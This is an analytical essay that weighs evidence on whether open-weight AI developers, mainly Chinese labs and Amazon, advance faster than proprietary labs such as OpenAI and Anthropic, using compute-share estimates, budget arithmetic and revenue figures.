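# Do several well-funded open-weight developers advance AI faster than a few proprietary labs?

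## What the question means and who the developers are

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large number of examples to generate text, code and other material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some companies publish their trained models, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Others keep the models on their own servers and sell access. The strongest models the public can use are of this second type. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that in early December 2026 the best downloadable model, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was about three months behind them. The best American downloadable model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

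Observers disagree about whether several well-funded open-weight developers advance AI faster than a few proprietary labs. The open-weight developers publish their work and can read one another's, so they might improve faster. But the proprietary labs have more money and chips, which may matter more. The open-weight developers may also be mostly repeating work that someone else did first.

### What an open-weight release contains

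A model is a collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. The weights hold most of what the model has learned, so a person who has them has a working model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

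The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is typical. It is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and has the weight files, a short description, a licence, a link to a technical report and a few lines of code for running the model with common tools. A rival developer may find the technical report as useful as the weights. The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) is more than fifty pages long. It explains the model's design, with equations, and describes the training software, the fixes for unstable training and the steps that followed the main training run.

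Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the full training code. Open-source software comes with its source code, which anyone can read, change and rebuild into a working program, whereas weights are closer to the finished program. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) therefore reserves the term "open source" for models released with their weights, data and code, such as the OLMo family from the research institute Ai2. Such models are rare among the most capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A rival can run and modify an open-weight model and copy the methods in its report, but can't retrain the same model from scratch to find out which choices improved its performance.

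People can use a proprietary, or closed, model only through its developer's products or a paid interface that other software sends requests to. Customers see the model's outputs but not how it works. Another developer can still collect those outputs and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation.

### How a developer makes a model

Engineers start by training small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training settings, and many of these trials fail. The computing power used for experiments and failed runs is called research compute, and the public rarely sees the results.

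The developer then chooses one design and trains it at full size, in what is called the final training run. For the larger of its two V4 models, DeepSeek used about 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. This is because it has a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by sending each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek also redesigned the model's attention, the part that lets each token draw on earlier ones, because attention needs steeply more computation as a text gets longer. DeepSeek estimates that V4 needs 27 percent as much computation per token as the company's previous model when the text is a million tokens long.

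In post-training, the stage after the base model is built, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and agent work (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools). It first trained each specialist on good examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, which is distillation within one company.

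A developer can now get a much stronger model from post-training alone. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*智谱正式发布GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to longer post-training on a far larger set of lengthy tasks. It reports that the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. Moonshot similarly developed Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 by using substantially more computing power for post-training, according to Kimi's launch post.

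All three stages produce knowledge that a rival might want. Economists call it a spillover when one developer pays for the trials and another reads the result in a report and uses it for free. Much of the dispute is about whether spillovers among open developers are large enough to outweigh the proprietary companies' resources.

### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that more than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models. Five of them matter most for the question of speed.

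DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou. Alibaba, the technology conglomerate, makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, which makes GLM, is the international brand of Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). MiniMax is listed on the stock market in Hong Kong. The five companies are not equally rich. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and concentrate on one flagship model each, while Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole range of models.

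Outside China, the French company Mistral has published model weights for years. In December 2026, Amazon released its first internally developed open-weight model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

These companies make up the open group. They publish weights and technical reports and can read one another's. Their funding is mostly separate, but Alibaba and the internet company Tencent are among Moonshot's backers, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

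The proprietary labs are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. One of them usually holds the frontier, meaning the highest capability of any publicly available model at a given date. A company counts as proprietary here if it keeps the weights of its most capable models private, as OpenAI and Google do even though they publish the weights of some other models.

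### Releases from January 2025 to December 2026

Lambert's timeline and the companies' own notices give this sequence:

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. Investors took fright, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- July 2025: Moonshot released Kimi K2, whose strengths were coding and the use of software tools.
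- February 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5 and reported, in *GLM-5* (2026), the best results of any open model across tests of reasoning, coding and agent work.
- April 2026: DeepSeek (2026) published a preview of V4 and made a million tokens the standard text length in its services.
- July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and called it the largest open-weight model in the world.
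- August 2026: Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety tests, because the model was so capable in cybersecurity, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported.
- October 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ever scored so high against the frontier. The weights followed on November 4.
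- December 2026: Amazon released Ergo, which Amazon (2026) ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reports.

Moonshot and Z.ai now sell a new model for up to two weeks before they publish its weights, so any measure of how far behind they are depends slightly on which date is used. The open group also has no settled leader, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were each at or near the top of it within a single year. One would expect this if they were learning from one another, but also if each were separately trying to catch up with the same proprietary models.

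### Three claims about speed

Open developers are catching up if their lag is shrinking. The lag is the time between a proprietary model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Measuring the change requires scores for both groups on a common scale at several dates. Suppose the open group is six months behind in one January and four months behind the next. In those twelve months, it has made progress that took the proprietary labs fourteen months. If the lag holds steady, both groups are moving at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far behind open models are and how fast the gap is closing.

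Much of the commentary concerns only the level open models have reached. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. That is good evidence that the two models were useful at that date, but a trend is harder to establish. They warn against using one set of tests to measure every model from the earliest onward, because each test reflects the period in which it was made.

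The claim that the open group improves faster than the proprietary labs goes further, because the version that interests most people also attributes the speed to openness itself. 董 (2026), in *两个广东人的五次撞车，撞出最强开源双雄的底气？*, a Chinese news feature about DeepSeek and Moonshot, argues that open release and mutual borrowing helped both companies advance faster than their own plans would have. A shrinking lag would not be enough to prove this, since a follower can close a gap while inventing very little if the leader has already shown what works. One would also need evidence that methods passed from one open developer to another and improved the models that adopted them, and a way to subtract what the group took from proprietary models. The claim could still be true even though the open group is behind, since the group may have started late or with fewer resources.

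Someone could reject both of those claims and still hold that the whole field moves faster because the open group exists. Proprietary labs can read published reports too, and a cheap rival gives them a reason to release sooner. However, Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that open models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the leading labs' profit margins. If those margins pay for research, the field might slow down. Nobody can observe the same years without open-weight models, so the evidence has to be indirect: published methods that appear in proprietary products, the timing of releases, or other industries where disclosure rules changed.

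董 cites a Stanford report that put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, while Anthropic's best model led its strongest Chinese competitor by only 2.7 percentage points. The feature counts this in China's favour. But the investment figure covers every kind of AI business in each country, so it doesn't show the ratio between Moonshot's research budget and Anthropic's. Because funding differs, "faster" could mean which side is moving faster now, or which would move faster if both had the same money and chips. If an open developer matched a proprietary lab's pace with a tenth of the computing power, neither would be moving faster, but the result would seem to favour openness unless the open developer needed less computing power because it copied the lab.

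US export controls have restricted the Chinese developers' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and the resulting shortage makes the equal-budget question hard to answer from their record. Amazon, an American company, is outside those restrictions, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes Ergo running on AI chips that Amazon makes itself. Yet Ergo arrived about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's model. Money and chips evidently don't determine on their own which developer is closer to the frontier, though Ergo is a first attempt and Moonshot has had several.

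## The case that open developers learning from one another progress faster

A developer's pace may also depend on how quickly it finds out what its rivals have learned. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, argued in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025) that American labs are bad at this. The leading labs keep their methods secret, so they learn each other's by paying huge sums to hire people who know them. Ng wrote that knowledge does spread, "but at high cost and slowly". Chinese companies publish their models, undercut each other's prices and compete for customers and staff. Ng expected many of them to fail and the survivors to be strong.

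Ng accepted that American models were ahead in 2025, but argued that a small company that grows fast can overtake a large one if it keeps growing for a few years. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels describes a talk in the summer of 2026 at which Ng called open release a "brilliant move" because it spreads knowledge quickly among Chinese companies, though Ng also said the closed American models were still in front. Neither the letter nor Gardels's account of the talk measures how fast knowledge travels in either country. Companies in both countries poach each other's employees, so any difference probably has to come from what they publish.

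Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3 models, makes a more specific version of the argument, based on cost. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, points out that most of the computing power behind a leading model goes to research and development, and much less to the final training run. When a Chinese lab publishes a thorough report, its peers learn which ideas work before spending much on testing them, so the labs avoid paying twice for the same research. Lambert thinks this could let them keep building models for longer than outsiders expect. These savings don't imply that open developers will overtake closed ones, and *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends an earlier Lambert essay on why open models will always be behind.

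The broadest claim comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Luong argues that Chinese labs have created a "shared technical commons", in which one company's improvement becomes the starting point for the next company's work. Luong cites two Chinese academics, Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, who think open models let developers explore more technical paths, share capabilities more easily and spread the cost of development.

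These accounts conflate several mechanisms: less duplicated research, more approaches tried at once, stronger competition, and unpaid work by outsiders. The evidence is strongest for less duplicated research.

### Fewer duplicated experiments

If one lab has published an attention design that works, along with the settings it used, another lab about to start trials of a new design can run one or two checks and move on.

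Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks the leading American labs waste a lot of effort because they are all doing more or less the same thing in isolation. Kevin Xu reports this view in Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* (2025). Xu adds that six American companies would spend an estimated $365 billion on data centres in 2025, and he suspects that a good part of this is redundant. The spending is weak evidence of duplicated research, because data centres also serve customers, and two companies with different customers both need them. Xu acknowledges that Alibaba, DeepSeek and others will also keep building their own infrastructure.

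A better guide to the possible savings is the share of a developer's computing power that goes to research.

### How much computing power goes to research

Two groups have estimated this share by very different methods. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the computing time behind Olmo 3, a family of fairly small models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Denain and Wu (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked from financial figures for three companies.

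| Developer and period | Total research and development compute | Share outside the final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 82.2% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 90.4% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 77.4% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 87.7% |

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The Olmo 3 figure counts actual use, so it has no error bars, but it covers only one family of models. Of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, 6.85 million went to failed runs, trial data mixtures, searches for good settings and tests of individual design choices. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours that Ai2 used to generate training data on a different kind of chip.

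An earlier accounting by Morrison and other colleagues, focused on pretraining (the long first stage that produces the base model), had found that development took only about half of the compute. They attribute the increase since then to the number of stages in a modern model, each with its own settings to tune. Development took 68.5 percent of the compute in Olmo 3's pretraining and more than 91 percent in every stage of post-training. A good published recipe could therefore remove the largest share of the work in post-training.

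The company figures are less certain. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research and development spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu estimated the number of calculations in each run, then converted it to dollars using plausible ranges for the price of a chip-hour and for how efficiently the chips worked. They repeated the conversion 50,000 times with different values from those ranges.

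The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, final training runs fall from 22.6 percent of the company's spending to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. The 12.2 percent figure is a lower bound, because the spending total still includes whatever research MiniMax did on video.

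For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $1 billion as one year's portion of a research cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. If it was three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would account for about 8 percent of it instead of 9.6, so the assumption doesn't affect the conclusion much.

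These are shares of spending. The research share of calculations is probably lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so each dollar buys fewer calculations. (Morrison and colleagues mention the same fact but infer that the research share would be higher, which seems to be a mistake.) Epoch AI's figures also include work that a rival's report can't replace, such as generating training data. About 80 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share spent on work other than final runs, and an upper limit on what sharing could save.

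### An illustrative budget

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much the labs would have to learn from each other. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there are N labs, each with b units of computing power, and each spends a share r of it on research. By reading the others' reports, each lab can also make use of a share s of every other lab's research. Its effective research budget is

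r·b·[1 + s(N − 1)]

If two secret labs split 500 units of computing power, each has 250. With r at 0.8, each does 200 units of research and learns nothing from the other. If five open labs split the same 500 units, each has 100 and does 80 units of research. If each open lab can use 37.5 percent of the other four's research, its effective budget is 80 × (1 + 0.375 × 4), or 200, the same as a secret lab's. At 50 percent, it is 240.

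A single lab with all 500 units would have 400 units of research and would duplicate nothing. The five open labs could match this only if each could use everything the others learned. So the arithmetic supports sharing over secrecy once there are several labs, but it doesn't support having several labs instead of one.

Each open lab also has only 20 units left for the final training run, against 50 for a secret lab. If the open labs spent half of their compute on research instead of 80 percent, they would have 50 units left too, but each would then have to use 75 percent of its peers' research to keep an effective budget of 200. That is twice the original requirement, and it seems like a lot to expect from technical reports.

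Even an effective budget of 240 might not produce much extra progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour, 20 percent more research compute gives about 8.5 percent more progress. Progress would rise by the full 20 percent only if the published reports also saved researchers' time in the same proportion.

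Secret labs also learn something from one another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning-model method within about two weeks of hearing that it existed. If that is true, knowledge sometimes moves much faster between American labs than Ng suggests. In the example, each secret lab would also reach 240 if it used a fifth of the other's research, or a tenth of the 400 units that the open labs do and publish. Lambert agrees that closed labs read the open reports, but thinks they gain less from them because they are some months ahead and have often already solved the same problems. That is plausible for most of what the open labs publish, but it wouldn't apply to a method that was new to everyone.

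In the example, both groups have the same total compute, but the leading proprietary labs actually have roughly ten times as much as some of their open rivals. Sharing among five labs can multiply each lab's research by five at most.

Nobody has measured s. Several things probably keep it well below one:

- Reports describe the design that worked in more detail than the ones that failed, and knowing about the failures is what would save a rival from repeating them.
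- A report usually comes out with the finished model, months after the experiments, and by then a peer may have run the same ones.
- Four reports may all teach the same lesson, which the formula would count four times.
- According to Lambert, building the best model means fitting together one's own chips, data and software, so a method that suits one lab may need retesting at another.

Lambert also complains that companies develop open tools into private versions, and the public versions then fall behind. In May 2026, Lambert could find no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. Trials and failed attempts took more than 90% of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning compute, so reinforcement learning is one of the areas where sharing would help most.

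### Why open developers still run so many experiments

Epoch AI objects that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Learning from other developers hasn't removed the need for experiments, though one might expect it to reduce their share of compute.

Denain and Wu looked for a smaller effect. A company that is behind can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, since final runs took up 22.6 percent of its budget, compared with 9.6 percent of OpenAI's. Z.ai, at 12.3 percent, doesn't clearly fit, and MiniMax looks much the same once its video models are left out. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

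The objection would refute the claim that openness makes experiments unnecessary, but Lambert claims only that peers don't have to invest as much in ideas that someone else has tested. A lab that saves money on one experiment can spend it on another. If every lab does this, the share of compute spent on research stays the same while the labs learn more. In the example above, the open labs spend 80 percent of their compute on research whether s is zero or one. So research can take up a large share of compute whether labs exchange many useful results or none.

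Z.ai's figures also predate most of the open releases it could have learned from. Half are for 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and all are from before Kimi K2. Accounts for 2026 would be more informative.

OpenAI's total spending of $5 billion is about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, though the periods differ. Z.ai and MiniMax evidently found a cheaper way to build capable models, but the totals don't show how much of the saving came from other open developers.

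### More approaches and harder competition

Sharing also makes it easier for labs to work on different problems. Xu describes open research as a system in which everyone knows roughly which problems others have solved, so people can work on the rest. Xu admits that this takes a lot of coordination and works less well in practice.

Any advantage that five labs have over two with the same total compute has to come from the variety of their ideas. The number of trials would be about the same, since a secret lab with 250 units of compute can run several projects at once. But five research teams with different leaders may disagree more about what is worth trying. Epoch AI gives another reason to expect variety, which is that a lab short of compute has to take risks on methods that might save a great deal of it. A lab with enormous training runs loses far more when a gamble fails, so it may prefer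 a recipe that it knows to work.

However, labs that read each other's reports may become more alike. If one company's design does well and the others adopt it, they save money but may drop the alternatives they were exploring. Their research then overlaps more, so each has less to learn from the next round of reports. Open developers gain most when they use each other's finished results but disagree about what to try next.

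Ng dwells most on competition, and the best example of it involves Alibaba. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just before the Chinese New Year holiday. According to Xu, Alibaba's chairman later said that its AI team had cancelled their travel plans and slept at the office until they had a competitive model, which Alibaba released on 28 January. Eight days is far too short to design a new model around a rival's report and train it from scratch, so the team must have had most of the model already. The story is good evidence that a rival's release can make a company hurry, but it gives little evidence about whether developers learn from one another.

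Proprietary labs also compete hard, and competition can shrink the open group. If two of the five open labs in the example went bankrupt and nobody replaced their funding, the effective budget of each remaining lab at s = 0.5 would fall from 240 to 160.

### What outside users contribute

Open-source software improves partly because its users repair it. Programmers sum this up as Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Someone who runs into a bug can read the code, fix the fault and send the correction to the program's maintainers, and everyone then gets the improved version.

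Lambert points out that open models have no such loop between users and developers. Suppose a user finds that a model keeps making mistakes about tax law. The fault lies in the model's weights, not in a line of code that someone could correct. The user can fine-tune a private copy, training it further on tax questions, but the developer can't simply transfer the altered weights to its next model. It has to work out what went wrong, collect suitable data and train again, so almost all the cost of improving the model stays with the developer.

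Outsiders do a lot of other work on open models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article about a Hugging Face report, covers the first seven months of 2026. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in that period were Chinese models they had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models, many of them tuned to their own hardware. This work makes the original models cheaper and easier to run. It gives the original developers some free engineering but little help in designing a better model.

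Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights lets a company like Moonshot use capacity that other firms have built. This mainly helps with distribution. It would speed up research only if it let Moonshot move some of its own chips from serving customers to running experiments.

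Luong counts this activity as evidence for the first of the paper's two feedback loops, in which wide use of open models leads to faster improvement. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But 85.6 percent of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, as 华尔街见闻 notes, so the number of derivatives is a poor measure of useful work.

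Luong also lists three advantages of the first loop. Labs can refine each other's base models without paying for pretraining, companies can adapt a good model to a narrow use, and a newcomer can become known quickly and attract staff and investors. As an example of the first, Luong cites a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, which was a good small model but neither company's best. The paper also mistakenly lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, the models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The second advantage is real but has more to do with applications, such as the video-captioning model that TikTok's owner ByteDance built from a Qwen model. The third could matter more for the speed of progress, because it might bring more well-funded labs into the group.

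In Luong's second loop, cheap open models make it easier for manufacturers to use AI, their machines produce data that nobody could collect from the internet, and developers use that data to build better models. At one Guangdong factory, AI trained on data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection and reduced equipment repairs by 20 percent. This loop doesn't depend on labs reading one another's reports, and Luong expects much of the data to be proprietary. It also mostly involves small, specialised models. Even for these, the supply of data isn't as good as China's industrial scale suggests. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading obstacle to better models.

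## The case that a few proprietary labs progress faster

Open developers may waste less research than secretive labs do, but they have far less money to fund it. Epoch AI reported in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Alibaba presumably comes much closer to their spending because it has a cloud business.

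A lab with less compute can run fewer experiments, has to train smaller models and can't serve as many customers. It could try to make up for this by inventing better methods than the richer labs, by copying theirs, or by distilling their models. Copying and distillation mostly help a lab catch up, so it would need better methods of its own to take the lead. Epoch AI adds that an efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. For example, if both adopt a method that halves the cost of training, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

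### Why poorer labs are unlikely to invent more

New methods come from experiments. A lab with ten times as much compute can test more ideas, and test each one at a size closer to the final model's.

A proprietary lab can also pay its researchers more. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for purchasing power, the American salaries are still about twice as high. This may partly explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

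The historical record also supports this case. Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model based on the Transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size and data, and the reasoning model. However, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai didn't exist in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google also published the design, so the example is good evidence that rich labs invent important things, but it doesn't show that secrecy helped them.

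DeepSeek has since invented and published methods of its own, such as MLA, a form of attention that needs less memory, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Google and OpenAI can use both. Researchers also carry knowledge in both directions when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, and others have left universities with few chips for companies with many. A proprietary lab can therefore learn from the open group while sharing little of its own research.

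An open developer with a new method does keep an advantage for a while. Epoch AI points out that a lab that copies a method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. Epoch AI is explaining why poor labs can't copy rich ones instantly, but the same delay applies when a rich lab copies a poor one.

### A tenfold gap in the research budget

The previous section's formula for a lab's effective research budget, r·b·[1 + s(N − 1)], gives some idea of how much sharing could compensate for a smaller budget. The same five open labs have 100 units of compute each and spend 80 percent of it on research. If each could use everything its four peers learned, its effective budget would be 400 units. A proprietary lab with 1,000 units that spends the same share on research would have 800, even if it learned nothing from other labs.

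If the proprietary lab does read the reports, it has more. Here it uses the same share of the open labs' research as they use of one another's:

| Share of others' published research that a lab can use | Effective budget of each open lab | Effective budget of the proprietary lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 800 |
| Half | 240 | 1,000 |
| All | 400 | 1,200 |

If open labs could use all of one another's research, it would take ten of them for each to reach 800 units. If they could use only half of it, it would take nineteen.

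The difference in progress is smaller than these ratios, because research compute has diminishing returns. In Greenblatt's model, with equal labour, a tenfold advantage in compute gives about 2.8 times as much progress, and a threefold advantage gives about 1.6 times as much. On these assumptions, sharing removes much but not all of the proprietary lab's advantage.

The formula leaves out the number and skill of the researchers, and the greater variety of approaches that five separate teams might try. It also omits the final training run, for which each open lab has 20 units and the proprietary lab has 200. Perhaps most importantly, it treats two experiments of 50 units as equal to one of 100, although some questions require the larger experiment.

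### Methods that work better at larger scale

The value of a new method can depend on how much compute a developer has. An earlier estimate found that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a developer using 2023 methods would need only one 22,000th of the calculations to get the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions were responsible for that estimated gain.

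Researchers took a small Transformer and swapped its components, one at a time, for older versions. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The modern components and the switch from the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, together made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that size.

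They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continued, the Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold at the compute budgets of 2023.

Another change that mattered more at larger scale was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 rule put too little into text, and a 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla, corrected this. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction contributed a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets, while all the changes whose value didn't depend on scale contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total improvement is about 3,360-fold,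 and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. For a developer with a tiny budget of 10^16 calculations, the total improvement might have been only twentyfold.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have most benefited developers with more compute. This would be true even if everyone learned of each method on the same day. By their figures, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent whenever compute grows 4.1-fold, so a lab with ten times the compute would have gained about 2.2 times as much from switching away from LSTMs. A lab with little compute may also fail to recognise a good method, because in a small test the method might look like a minor improvement or even make the model worse. The lab lacks the compute to run the larger test that would reveal the method's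 value.

It is less clear how much this matters for DeepSeek or Moonshot. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also covers nothing after 2023, which excludes reasoning models and most recent work on reinforcement learning. And DeepSeek isn't small by the study's standards. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek's V4 took about 10^25 calculations, hundreds of times the compute budget that the study uses for 2023. DeepSeek would miss only methods whose value shows up in experiments that OpenAI can run but that are too large for DeepSeek. If such methods exist, the labs that found them have little reason to publish them.

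*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress depended on scale, but suggests this may be because developers' budgets were growing, which led them to come up with methods that suit large budgets. If so, developers short of chips might find good methods for smaller budgets by looking for them.

In the model from *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with modest budgets eventually catch up with the frontier, as long as some progress continues to reach the whole field. But innovations that a leading company keeps secret could slow them down a great deal.

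### Being ahead and moving faster

A lab with ten times the compute will probably be ahead, but it won't necessarily progress faster. If both labs' budgets grow at the same rate, the poorer lab reaches each level of compute a fixed time after the richer one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute is about 20 months behind. If training also becomes twice as efficient every year for both labs, it is about 13 months behind.

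The measured lag is much shorter. Raschka's estimate for December 2026 was three months. In July, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert is surprised that the best closed models haven't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. One reason may be that the gap between open developers and the leaders is smaller in training-run size than in total budget. Open developers seem to save on research by borrowing from one another or from the proprietary labs.

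Proprietary labs therefore progress faster only if their advantage grows. It could grow if their revenue pays for ever more research, or if their own AI systems speed up that research.

### Revenue pays for more research

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and charge little more than the cost of the chips. The developer has to compete with that price, so it has trouble recovering what it spent on research. A lab that keeps its weights private can charge more and put the difference into the next model.

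Anthropic's finances show how large the difference can be. The company had $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Revenue was fourteen times that of a year earlier (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion.

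In those six months, Anthropic's compute bill was about 25 times what MiniMax and Z.ai together had spent on research and development compute in a year, by Epoch AI's earlier estimates. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's total includes the chips that serve customers, and the Chinese figures are from 2024 and 2025. Even so, the gap may well have widened.

Anthropic plans to spend much more. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Customers have evidently paid for most of its spending so far, which fits the revenue argument.

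The argument depends on how fast the labs grow, and the evidence on that is mixed. Todd (2026) estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If a lab started with ten times its rivals' research budget, and its budget grew tenfold in a year while theirs grew fourfold, it would end the year with 25 times their budget. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, although Mowshowitz thinks it probably picked up again in the fourth. Todd also expects competition from open models to keep prices below what AI is worth to customers, which would leave the proprietary labs less to reinvest.

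Customers also give developers data for improving their models. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes a loop in which people doing serious work with American models expose the models' failures, developers use those failures to train better models, and the better models attract more such people. Lambert similarly argues that reinforcement learning for coding agents works best on tasks that resemble real work, and that a company whose customers use its agent every day has plenty of them. When a bank runs Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi on its own servers, Moonshot doesn't find out where the model went wrong.

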